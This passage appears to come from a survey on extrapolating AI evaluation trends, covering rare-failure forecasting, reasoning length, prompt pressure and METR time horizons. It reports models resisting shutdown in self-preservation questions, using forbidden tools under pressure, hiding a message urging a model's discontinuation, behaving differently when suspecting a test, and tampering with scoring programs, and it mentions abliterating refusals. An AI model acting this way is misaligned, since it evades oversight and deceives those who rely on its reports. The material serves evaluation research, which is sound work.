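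All these forecasts require estimates of small probabilities, and brute-force sampling takes a lot of compute. Sampling from a version of the model in which the failure is common takes less. Angell and colleagues make such a version by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations so that it refuses less. They sample answers from the steered model and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the steered model. A harmful answer that the steered model is 200 times as likely to write counts as 1/200 of a failure.

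This technique, importance sampling, gives the right result on average, provided the steered model can produce every harmful answer the original could. With 1,000 samples per question, most estimates agreed with brute-force estimates from 10,000. The researchers estimate an overall saving of 10 to 20 times.

Pernice and Aranguri report a larger saving in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), where a rollout is one sampled answer. Their method is itself an extrapolation. They used Qwen 3 4B and an "abliterated" copy, from which someone had removed the internal direction associated with refusing. At each token, they blended the two models' logits, the raw scores that determine how likely each next token is:

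blended logits = α·(original) + (1 − α)·(abliterated)

At α = 0 this is the abliterated model, and at α = 1 it is the original. For each harmful prompt, the procedure was:

1. Start at α = 0.95 and move towards 0 in steps of 0.05, sampling 10 answers at each step, until the blended model complies at least half the time.
2. Move back towards 1, sampling up to 100 answers at each step, until a step has no compliant answers.
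3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate against α, and extend it to α = 1.

Suppose the blended model complies 40% of the time at α = 0.4, 8% at 0.5 and 1.6% at 0.6. The rate falls by a factor of five with each step of 0.1, so at α = 1 it would be 0.0026%, or about 1 in 39,000. If the rate actually fell by a factor of six per step beyond the last measurement, it would be 1 in 81,000 at α = 1. An undetected change in the trend therefore matters here too, though α can't go past 1, which limits how far we have to extrapolate.

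To check the method, Pernice and Aranguri sampled 100,000 answers from the original model for each of 200 harmful prompts. They kept the prompts on which the model never complied in 100 attempts and tested how well the method predicted which of these would get at least one compliant answer in 100,000. It did this as well as direct sampling with up to 30 times as many answers, and better than importance sampling.

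The measure was AUROC, which depends only on how the forecasts rank the prompts and would be the same if every forecast were ten times too high. The saving therefore applies to finding the risky prompts. There is less evidence that the forecast rates themselves are right, and it consists of plots for individual prompts. The result also comes from one small model and one kind of failure. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is an empirical finding that may not hold elsewhere, and that the method needs a second model in which the failure is more common. Removing refusals makes compliance with harmful requests common, but it might not do the same for a hidden backdoor or for deception.

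Pernice and Aranguri point out that this method estimates how often a model fails on a given prompt, while Jones and colleagues forecast how bad the worst prompt in a larger collection will be. A developer could combine the two by using an altered model to estimate p for each test query, then using the tail fit to forecast results for a larger number of queries. Outside evaluators usually couldn't estimate p this way, because it requires the model's logits.

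### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

More queries give a model more chances to fail, while longer reasoning changes its answers. Longer reasoning usually helps on hard problems, but Gema and colleagues built new tasks on which it makes the answers worse, and also retested the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks. They tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, and varied the length of reasoning in two main ways. In the controlled version, the prompt set a budget, such as 1,024 or 4,096 tokens, and told the model to use all of it, or the researchers chose OpenAI's low, medium or high setting. In the natural version, the prompt set no budget, and the researchers sampled five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy across the ranks.

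The simplest task was counting. The prompt states, for example, that you have an apple and an orange, then includes up to five distractors (irrelevant sentences about probabilities or snippets of Python code), and finally asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. With the probability sentences, Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect without reasoning but fell to between 85% and 90% with long reasoning. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. OpenAI's o3 stayed nearly perfect at every budget, and with the Python snippets it improved with longer reasoning. In their written reasoning, the Claude models returned to the irrelevant details and tried to use everything in the prompt.

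In a more realistic task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, and its errors grew. Adding 8 or 16 solved examples to the prompt removed the decline in accuracy for almost every model, so the trend depended on the prompt, as it did for PaLM on the prize tasks.

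On logic puzzles, longer answers were less accurate for all nine models when the prompt didn't demand more reasoning. When it did, accuracy rose overall for four of the nine, including all three Claude models, although for Opus 4 it rose, fell and then recovered.

The two versions differ in what they can show about cause. In the natural version, a model may write a long answer because it has already gone wrong and is trying to recover. Gema and colleagues describe the longest answers as full of excessive hypothesis testing and second-guessing, which could be either a cause or a result of the errors. A developer who saw only the natural trend on the puzzles might cut the reasoning budget and lose accuracy. The counting task is better evidence that longer reasoning harms accuracy, because the Claude models got worse in both versions. They also got worse when the prompt set a budget but told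 them they didn't have to use it all.

### Longer reasoning and self-preservation

Gema and colleagues also ran 15 sets of safety questions with increasing reasoning budgets. The clearest trend was in the set on self-preservation, which includes questions such as how the model feels about being unplugged because a better assistant exists. The share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning grew longer. For o3, the share rose from 72% to 76%, and for DeepSeek R1 it stayed between 71% and 72%.

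A 13-point fall across 953 questions is too large to be noise. But the researchers singled out this test because its trend was clear, and results for most other combinations of model and test were flat or noisy. The questions also measure what a model writes about being turned off, which may differ from what it would do. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any preference about being turned off. With a long budget, it described reluctance about ending, but often questioned whether the preference was real or simulated. An evaluator who tested only short reasoning would still have recorded a rate 13 points too high for the longest budget, and one who relied on o3's trend would have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

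### Why one trend doesn't stand in for another

Evaluators can't use tests of larger models as a substitute for tests of longer reasoning. Larger models did worse on the old prize tasks, but longer reasoning mostly didn't hurt performance on them. On the new counting task, models that were nearly perfect without reasoning got worse as they reasoned longer. Gema and colleagues conclude that increasing model size and increasing reasoning length expose different flaws. A test suite built to catch failures in larger models could therefore miss failures caused by longer reasoning. Ordinary arithmetic benchmarks also missed these failures, although the models used fewer than 1,000 reasoning tokens on those problems.

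Later work supports the finding about distractors. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated the natural version on four other benchmarks. Without distractors, longer answers were less accurate on two benchmarks and more accurate on the other two. When the researchers added distractors to the prompt, longer answers were less accurate on all four, for every model tested. This result is broader than the original but has the same weakness, because the model chose the length of its answers. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes an inverted U, in which accuracy rises with output length and then falls once the output becomes unstable and repetitive. An evaluator who tested only short budgets would see accuracy rise but miss the later fall.

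*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) separates three ways to use inference compute: reasoning longer in one attempt, making many complete attempts and then voting on or checking them, and searching through partial answers. The paper argues that results become hard to compare when researchers treat all three as one "budget", because each fails in its own way. For example, *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) tested beam search, which keeps the N most promising partial answers at every step. DeepSeek R1's accuracy dropped sharply once N exceeded 2, even though a larger N uses more compute. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), extra compute helps most when it produces varied, relevant attempts and there is a reliable way to choose between them.

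Evaluators can often avoid extrapolating over reasoning length. The developer sets the largest reasoning budget, so evaluators can test the model at that budget and at several smaller ones. They can't run a billion test queries, so they still need to forecast behavior at that scale, and each forecast applies only to the reasoning budget used in the test. If the medicine chatbot will offer both a quick mode and a long-reasoning mode, the evaluators need to fit the tail separately for each.

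## Stronger prompts and rising pressure on the same model

Users may also push a model harder than its testers did. Evaluators try to prepare for this by using more intense prompts that add a deadline, threaten to replace the model, promise it more autonomy or give it a goal that conflicts with its instructions. They then want to know what a still stronger prompt would do, but they can only rank prompts by intensity, whereas they can count queries and reasoning tokens.

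### Why the slope depends on the labels

Suppose the chatbot agrees with a false claim 10%, 20% and 40% of the time under three increasingly strong prompts. If evaluators number the prompts 1, 2 and 3, agreement seems to accelerate, and a straight line fitted to these rates gives a forecast of 53% for a stronger prompt numbered 4. If they instead number the same three prompts 1, 2 and 4 and the stronger one 8, the rates lie exactly on a line, and the forecast is 80%. The forecasts differ because the numbers only rank the prompts by strength. A prompt numbered 2 need not be twice as strong as one numbered 1, so the slope of the line depends on how the evaluators chose the numbers.

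Like rescaling a score, renumbering the levels without changing their order can't turn a rise into a fall. But the order may be wrong for some models, since one may respond more to a threat and another to a plea. A drop in the rate from one level to the next could therefore mean that the extra pressure backfired or that the evaluators ranked the prompts wrongly for that model.

### A forbidden tool and twelve levels of pressure

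*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) is a large test that uses a scale of this kind. A model acts as an agent with a task and two simulated tools, one permitted and one forbidden, either of which is supposed to complete the task. The system prompt names the forbidden tool and describes the harm it would do. The permitted tool always returns an error, so the model has to keep trying, give up or use the forbidden one. The 979 scenarios cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical hazards, and self-proliferation, in which an AI system copies itself or acquires resources.

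Up to twelve messages then raise the pressure. Each run uses one of six kinds of pressure: time, money, scarce resources, threats to the agent, offers of power, or weaker monitoring. A message about time combines five factors, including the deadline (from over six months to under an hour), the loss from delay (from under 5% to over 95%) and the interval between progress checks (from a month to a second). Later messages also come from more senior people. The combined pressure level has no unit, although each factor does, and the researchers set the order of the levels by design.

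The table shows the percentage of runs in which a model used the forbidden tool. The last column gives the average level at which it did so, counting only those runs.

| Model | Before any pressure message | By level 12 | By level 12, with a harmless-sounding tool name | Average level of first use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2 | 10.5 | 40.3 | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 12.2 | 47.1 | 1.8 |
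| o4-mini | 7.8 | 15.8 | 59.3 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 46.1 | 61.4 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 79.0 | 84.3 | 1.1 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash started within 0.1 points of each other and ended more than 65 points apart, so a test without pressure would not have shown which one would give way. Models also gave way at different levels of pressure. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost reached its final rate by level 4, while GPT-4o's rate climbed steadily across the range. An evaluator who stopped at level 4 would have seen nearly all of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures but missed many of GPT-4o's.

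These curves show the share of runs that have failed so far. A run ends when the model first uses the forbidden tool, so the curves can only rise. Suppose a model had a 10% chance of failing at each of the thirteen stages, however strong the message. Its curve would still climb from 10% to 75%. To find out whether stronger messages make failure more likely, evaluators should divide the failures at each stage by the number of runs that reached it.

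Even that would not isolate the effect of pressure, because the whole history stays in the prompt. By level 6, the prompt contains the messages from the five earlier levels and may also contain many failed calls to the permitted tool. Sehwag and colleagues found that over 90% of GPT-4o's forbidden calls came immediately after a pressure message, which suggests that the messages had an effect. But any new message might have prompted another attempt. A control with twelve neutral messages would test this.

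Wording outside the pressure scale could have a larger effect than the full scale. Applying all twelve levels of pressure raised o4-mini's rate by 8 points. Giving the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name raised it by another 43.5 points, although the warning about the tool's consequences stayed the same. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, pressure added 74 points and the new name added less than one. A forecast for a stronger message therefore holds only for the tool names used in the test.

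### Estimating each setting separately

A study can avoid arbitrary spacing by fitting no slope. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins et al., 2026), a preregistered study mainly by the UK AI Security Institute, varied twelve features of a scenario independently. It tested 23 models in 11 environments and collected 628,653 samples. It counted unsanctioned behaviour, meaning behaviour that a person in charge would disapprove of. In one environment, the model could hide a message that advised the chief executive to discontinue the model.

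Six of the features were strategic, meaning that they should matter to a system pursuing aims of its own:

- whether the prompt gives the model a goal
- whether its goal conflicts with what people want
- whether someone threatens to replace or restrict it
- whether people will review its actions
- whether the unsanctioned act would work
- whether its reasoning is private

The other six included instructions to act independently, instructions not to misbehave, the amount of irrelevant text and the date. The statistical model was a logistic regression:

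P(unsanctioned act) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)))

Here b is a baseline for each model and environment, and each c is the contribution of one feature at its current setting. A feature with five settings gets five separate values, so nobody has to decide how far apart the settings are. But the statistical model can't extrapolate, because it has no value for a sixth setting until someone tests one.

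Effects appear as odds ratios. An effect of 2:1 doubles the odds, which raises a rate from 5% to about 10%, or from 33% to 50%. Effects multiply, so two prompt features that each double the odds would together raise a 5% rate to about 17%. This assumes neither feature changes the other's effect, which may not be true when a prompt combines several kinds of pressure.

Stated goals, goal conflicts, instructions not to misbehave, and instructions about acting independently had the largest effects. Of the cases where a stated goal or a goal conflict clearly affected one model in one environment, 92% were increases in unsanctioned behaviour. Threats had less consistent effects, and whether the act would work made little difference. Järviniemi and colleagues take this last result as some evidence that the models respond more to salient parts of the story than to consequences, though they had also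 made the act's chance of working less prominent in the text.

Strategic features accounted for slightly over half of what the regression explained, but with considerable uncertainty. The share was anywhere between 30% and 70% for most models, and the data for six were too inconclusive to use. More capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflict, though sensitivity varied widely between models. Part of that trend may be harmless. In the environment with the largest effects, recent Claude models failed to send an email the user had asked for, often because they stopped to ask for clarification.

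The study also identifies a way evaluators can create a steep trend by accident. The first versions of the environments produced almost no unsanctioned behaviour, so the researchers had to revise them. If evaluators revise only the version with a threat until it produces failures, and then remove the threat, the failure rate will probably fall even if the threat had no effect, because they kept a wording that happened to score high. Järviniemi and colleagues tested their revisions on random combinations of features to reduce this bias.

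### A trend that runs opposite ways in two languages

*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026), a single-author preprint from March, reports a trend with enough levels to test a forecast. In each run, ten AI agents played residents of a facility over 15 turns, while scripted events escalated from social friction to sexual coercion. Some agents had an extra instruction, always in English, to refuse harmful acts and protect vulnerable people. The share of agents with this instruction has a real unit, unlike pressure. Fukui raised it from 0 to 100%, with 15 runs at each level in each language.

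The outcome is an index of "collective pathology":

index = z(private thoughts) + z(sexual content) − z(protective speech)

Each z is the number of standard deviations above or below an average. Fukui detected private thoughts by looking for brackets or asterisks, and the other two by matching lists of keywords.

| Share of agents with the instruction | Index in Japanese | Index in English |
|---|---|---|
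| 0% | −0.521 | 1.270 |
| 20% | −0.344 | 0.319 |
| 50% | 0.199 | 0.104 |
| 80% | 0.250 | −0.390 |
| 100% | 1.001 | −1.218 |

In English, the index fell as more agents received the instruction. In Japanese it rose, which Fukui calls alignment backfire.

A least-squares line through the first four Japanese values forecasts 0.55 at 100%, and the measured value was 1.00. This gap of 0.45 is no evidence that the trend changed. Individual runs at 100% had a standard deviation of 1.64, so the average of 15 runs has a standard error of 0.42. The forecast has its own error of about 0.5 if runs at the other shares varied by a similar amount. The matching English forecast is −0.84, and the measured value was −1.22.

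Extending either line gave the correct direction. But an evaluator who had tested only in English would have expected the index to fall in Japanese too. Applying a trend to a new language would have caused a more serious error here than extending it by 20 percentage points.

It is much less clear that the Japanese groups behaved worse. With the instruction, they produced more protective speech, which lowers the index, so private thoughts or sexual keywords must have raised it. The same keywords can appear when an agent takes part in an act and when it names the act to object. An agent that puts its doubts in brackets also may not have withdrawn from the group, although the index counts this as withdrawal. When the script reached forced intimacy, fully instructed Japanese groups refused 74% of the time and English ones 37%.

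Fukui did not preregister this study, although the abstract describes all four studies in the preprint as preregistered. The difference between 0% and 100% in Japanese was only just significant (p = 0.038). The preprint describes standardising the scores within each combination of share and language, but this can't be accurate because it would make every average in the table zero.

Fukui followed up with 1,174 runs in 16 languages. In the eight languages where the instruction had initially failed to lower the index, the overall slope was close to zero and not significant. This is better evidence that the instruction fails in some languages than that it generally does harm. In a further test on three models, the index fell in English for all three, but whether it rose in Japanese depended on the model.

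### How smooth responses can tip a group

The trends in Fukui's larger study were gradual, and a line with a bend at 50% fitted no better than a straight one. But a group can also change abruptly when every member responds smoothly. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, showed this with groups of agents that choose between two opinions, A and B. At each step, one agent reads everyone else's opinion and picks its own. Let m be the share supporting A minus the share supporting B. The chance of picking A was close to

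P(A) = ½·[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

The function tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. The constant β measures how strongly an agent follows the majority, and h measures its own preference for A.

A large group settles where the agents' choices reproduce the split they see, so that m = tanh(β(m + h)). If β is above 1, this equation has two stable solutions whenever h is closer to zero than

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β)·artanh√(1 − 1/β)

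With β = 2 and h = 0.1, which is inside the limit of 0.27, the group settles at about 99% support for A if starting support for B is below roughly 60%, and at about 3% if it is above. If starting support for B moves from 59% to 61%, a single agent's chance of picking A drops only from 42% to 38%, but the group settles on B instead of A.

Suppose the group has settled on A, and someone adds stubborn agents that support B whatever the others do. The split that everyone sees includes these stubborn agents. The same equation then gives the following results for 50 ordinary agents.

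| Stubborn agents added | Ordinary agents supporting A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 5 | 97% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 14 | 83% |
| 15 | 3% |

Extending a line through the first three rows gives about 90% at 15. The group doesn't recover if the stubborn agents are then removed, because 3% is also a stable state without them. In a real group of 50, chance would make the tipping point less sharp.

De Marzo and colleagues saw the same pattern in experiments with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. In Gemma 3 27B, over 60% of the pairs fell in the region with two stable states. For one of these pairs, 35 stubborn agents switched the opinion of a group of 50, and the group kept the new opinion after they left. On renewable energy, where the model's own preference was stronger, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

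The tipping points were also predictable. The researchers measured how agents respond to different majorities, put β and h into the equation, and got thresholds close to those they observed. The group's trend gives little warning of a tipping point, so evaluators would do better to extrapolate from how individual agents respond. The evidence covers agents that have no memory and state one of two opinions without discussion. The study uses "misaligned" to mean only that a group holds the opinion its members would not otherwise favour.

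### When a stronger prompt becomes a different test

A prompt can become so strong that the test no longer measures the same thing. At the top of the PropensityBench time scale, the deadline is less than an hour away, urgency is fifty times normal and someone checks progress every second. A model may treat such a message as fiction and play along, or ignore it. Sehwag and colleagues had 54 reviewers judge whether the scenarios were realistic and coherent, and removed any flagged as incoherent. But people's judgements don't show how a model interprets the strongest messages. None of the five studies in this section tested implausibility directly by making the scenario less believable while keeping the pressure constant. The closest result is from Järviniemi and colleagues, who found that adding more irrelevant background text to an environment increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's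 models, reduced it in Meta's and had almost no effect on Google's.

There is some evidence that stronger scenarios make models suspect a test. In the Claude 4.5 models, goal conflicts and threats tended to raise the odds that a model mentioned being tested, though at most by a factor of about two. Even an effect of that size could distort a trend. Suppose that a suspicious model always behaves well, and that suspicion rises from 20% to 33% of runs, which doubles the odds. If the failure rate among unsuspecting runs rises from 20% to 30%, the measured rate rises only from 16% to 20%, and the test misses more than half of the increase. This calculation assumes that suspicion improves behaviour, which the study did not test. A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it.

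Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, distinguish urgent language in a prompt from the pressure that builds up when tools fail, budgets run out and permitted options disappear. In a preliminary test, they gave travel-planning agents more than fifty steps or unreliable tools, without any urgent messages, and the agents met fewer of their constraints. This is evidence that events alone can matter, but an agent may also lose track of a rule in a long task. Jiang and Tang attribute the failures of smaller models under pressure mainly to forgetting.

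Their main experiment combined urgent requests with rules that stood in the way of the goal. GPT-4o satisfied 71% of the constraints under low pressure and 55% under high pressure, while its task success rose from 61% to 69%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's constraint satisfaction fell from 69% to 47%, and its task success also fell. In one case, an agent had to reach Tokyo by 09:00 without flying, but the fastest train would arrive five hours late. The agent booked a flight when the request was worded urgently and refused when it was not, although the train was just as late in both versions.

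PropensityBench similarly mixes the two. The permitted tool fails from the start, and models used the forbidden one in an average of 18.6% of runs before any pressure message arrived. By level 12, after more messages and more failures, they used it in 46.9%. Neither study tested the same pressure both as an event and as a statement, for example by ending the task after ten minutes in one version and only announcing that limit in the other. Jiang and Tang acknowledge that their pressure was textual and had no material consequences. They regard their results as a lower bound on the risk in real use, but without that comparison, the real risk could be higher or lower than their results suggest.

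## Trends over release dates and the upper limit of the tests

Release dates are measured in real units, unlike levels of pressure in a prompt. The best-known evaluation trend comes from METR, a research non-profit that plots models' time horizons on software tasks against their release dates. On its chart, the time horizon has doubled every few months for years. By 2026, the newest models could do most of the longest tasks in the test.

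### From task times to a time horizon

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the method. METR's current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in 79 families, such as writing a function or training a classifier. A program scores every answer. METR then works as follows:

1. Time professional software engineers on each task, typically in about four attempts, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks there was no valid measurement, so METR uses an expert's value.
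2. Run each model on the tasks several times and record success or failure. The time the model takes doesn't count.
3. Fit a logistic curve to each model's results:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes. The constant α sets the height of the model's curve, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At 50% success the left-hand side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. At 80% the left-hand side is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β) minutes.

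The two horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. These imply a β of about 0.41, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the model's odds of success by a third. On the same curve, its 95% horizon is about 2 minutes.

The psychologist Gary Marcus thinks 50% is too low a bar. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he points out that a suite that looks exhausted at 50% success still has room at 80% and more at 95%. But the 80% figure comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% figure. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) explains that this curve has only two constants, so it can't fit short and long tasks independently. If a model starts to solve more of the very long tasks, the curve flattens, and its 80% horizon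 can fall even though the model does no worse on short tasks.

### From horizons to a doubling time

METR's second step is a least-squares line through the logarithms of the horizons, plotted against release date. If the line rises by b doublings a month, the doubling time T is 1/b months, and the projection m months ahead is

later horizon = present horizon × 2^(m/T)

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates for several well-known models.

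| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the time horizon grew 45-fold in 29 months, doubling every 5.3 months. Extending that trend to February 2026 gives 6.6 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was nearly twice as long, but its 95% interval ran from about 5 to 66 hours, which includes the value the trend predicts. Many readers nevertheless took the estimate as a sign that progress had sped up.

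The assumed doubling time matters more in longer forecasts. If 12 hours is right for February 2026, a doubling every seven months, close to the average rate from 2019 to 2025, gives 39 hours a year later. A doubling every four months, the rate often quoted for recent models, gives 96 hours. The record also doesn't establish that growth is exponential. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four plausible curves that matched the past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Moss also argues that the published 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

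### Two extrapolations in one chart

Evaluators can extrapolate to later release dates, to horizons longer than the tasks in the suite, or to both. Using the models up to o1 to predict GPT-5's 3-hour horizon extrapolates only in date, because the suite already had tasks longer than that. Claiming that an existing model has a 40-hour horizon extrapolates only in task length, because the suite's longest tasks take people about 30 hours. The forecast of a 96-hour horizon for February 2027 extrapolates in both date and task length.

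The suite has few long tasks, even well below 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the tasks used to estimate the original horizons mostly took people 8 hours or less. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, counts 19 tasks longer than 8 hours in the newer suite and reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. METR treats estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with this suite, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new estimates.

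The long tasks are too few to estimate a long horizon precisely. If β = 0.4 and all 19 tasks take people 10 hours, a model with a 40-hour horizon would succeed on 69% of them and one with an 80-hour horizon on 77%. With one attempt at each task, that is about 13 successes versus 15, and chance alone typically changes the count by about two. David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement behind the Opus 4.6 estimate was "extremely noisy."

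Small decisions about scoring then have large effects. Suppose a model passes 15 of 20 ten-hour tasks, but three of those passes come from tampering with the scoring program. The same formula gives a horizon of 67 hours if the evaluators count those three as successes and 20 hours if they count them as failures. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR scored cheating.

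Statistical choices also affect the results. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in its curve fitting lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. METR says its results are becoming more sensitive to such choices as models approach the upper limit of its task suite.

The obvious remedy is to add harder tasks, which METR had already done once. METR (2026) introduced Time Horizon 1.1 in January and re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The new estimates generally fell within the old intervals. That is reassuring about the overlap between the two suites, but it can't show whether the trend would continue with still longer tasks.

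### When a longer task is not a harder one

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption in October 2026. They replaced log₂(t) with a flexible curve (a spline) that could rise at different rates but never fall, and fitted one shared spline to the results of 26 models. Their fuller version also gives each task its own difficulty and allows for similarities between tasks in a family.

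It also accounts for the similarity between repeated runs. If runs were independent, all of a model's attempts at a task would end the same way in about 60% of cases. In METR's data they did so in 83%, so ten runs on one task give much less information than one run on each of ten tasks.

Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, and close to a straight line elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look equal on METR's chart. The correction matters most for GPT-4-era models, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates for these models fall outside METR's 95% intervals.

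The researchers tested their curves on task families left out of the fit. Both versions had better average scores than the straight-line baseline on all 12 accuracy measures, though for most individual models the difference was too small to distinguish from noise. *BRIDGE* (2026), by contrast, fits a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time on METR's tasks and accounts for 81% of the variation. The two results can both be right, because a line can fit the whole range from seconds to many hours well and still miss a flat stretch in the middle.

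Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They found that METR's published horizons, after rescaling, match their estimates of model ability almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own corrected horizons do. METR's chart may therefore record ability on these tasks well but have slightly misleading labels in minutes.

Nobody knows what the relation between task length and difficulty looks like above 30 hours. If difficulty levels off again, a small gain in ability would raise the horizon steeply. If difficulty climbs faster, the horizon could stall while models kept improving. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect a straight line there, and they warn that checks built on the straight-line model would not detect a bend.

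Cotra gives a reason to expect levelling off. People can rarely split an hour of debugging between several workers, but they can split a month-long project and nearly always split one that takes several years. If many long projects are collections of shorter ones, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because someone has to keep the whole project in view, and dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. A colleague has proposed instead measuring the calendar time a large team would need, which would rate easily split tasks as less difficult.

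### How far the human times can be trusted

The human times used to build the chart are also estimates. METR treats each as exact, although some are based on few attempts and others on an expert's judgement. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried that uncertainty through to the horizons and the doubling time.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. Allowing for uncertain human times widened the horizons' intervals by 14%, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

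If every human time is too short by a factor of 2.3, every horizon is too short by the same factor. On a logarithmic scale, correcting the error moves the whole line up by 1.2 doublings without changing its slope. With a four-month doubling time, the correction changes the date at which a model reaches a given horizon by about five months.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope. METR may have assigned stronger engineers to harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test this because METR had not published the necessary data. Suppose the recorded times are right for one-minute tasks, but ordinary engineers would need 32 hours for tasks recorded as 16 hours, with the error growing evenly in between. Going from the one-minute tasks to the longest ones would then take 10.9 doublings instead of 9.9, so the true doubling time would be about 9% shorter than the measured one.

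### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published its next revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which covers public models and the abilities most relevant to speeding up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the earlier suite, along with more open-ended ones.

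Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at work that calls for judgement than at coding. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

These results weaken the case for a single trend line. Developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a program can check the answer. Coding allows such checks, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was the right choice. An evaluator who extends the coding trend to all of AI research assumes that progress in coding carries over to work that is harder to check.

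The longer tasks also bring back the problem of measuring how long humans take. If METR has to estimate the time for a task because it can't pay engineers to spend weeks on it, errors in those estimates affect only the top of the chart, which can change the doubling time.

### Forecasts that proved too low, and one that may be too high

In January 2026, when the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours by the end of the year. Doubling a little less than twice a year would have brought the horizon to just under 20 hours, but she raised her median in case the recent trend was faster. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

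Seven weeks later she called the forecast much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached an estimated 12 hours with ten months of the year remaining. She now guessed that the figure would exceed 100 hours by December on the sort of task in METR's suite, but she doubted that her colleagues could build the tasks needed to measure it.

Her error came largely from the trend she chose. Starting from five hours in late November 2025, a doubling every four months gives 48 hours by the end of 2026, above the top of her range. But the January forecast counts as a miss more because she revised her judgement than because of any measurement. Marcus reports METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview, released in the spring, as sixteen hours, which is still below her median and already at the limit of the old suite.

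The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, saw a similar pattern with cyberattack tasks. It first estimated that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months and later revised that to 4.7 months, but new models then exceeded the faster trend too. Over a year, task length grows by a factor of 2.8 if it doubles every 8 months and 5.9 if it doubles every 4.7 months.

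Not every forecast erred in that direction. In the fast scenario of *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, models can by late 2026 complete software tasks that take people months. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, calculates that this is more than 100 times the length of the real research tasks that models can do. Yet Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers the pace of research several months ahead of the same scenario. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.) Whether a forecast looks too fast or too slow therefore depends on which quantity people check.

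### Benchmark horizons and real research work

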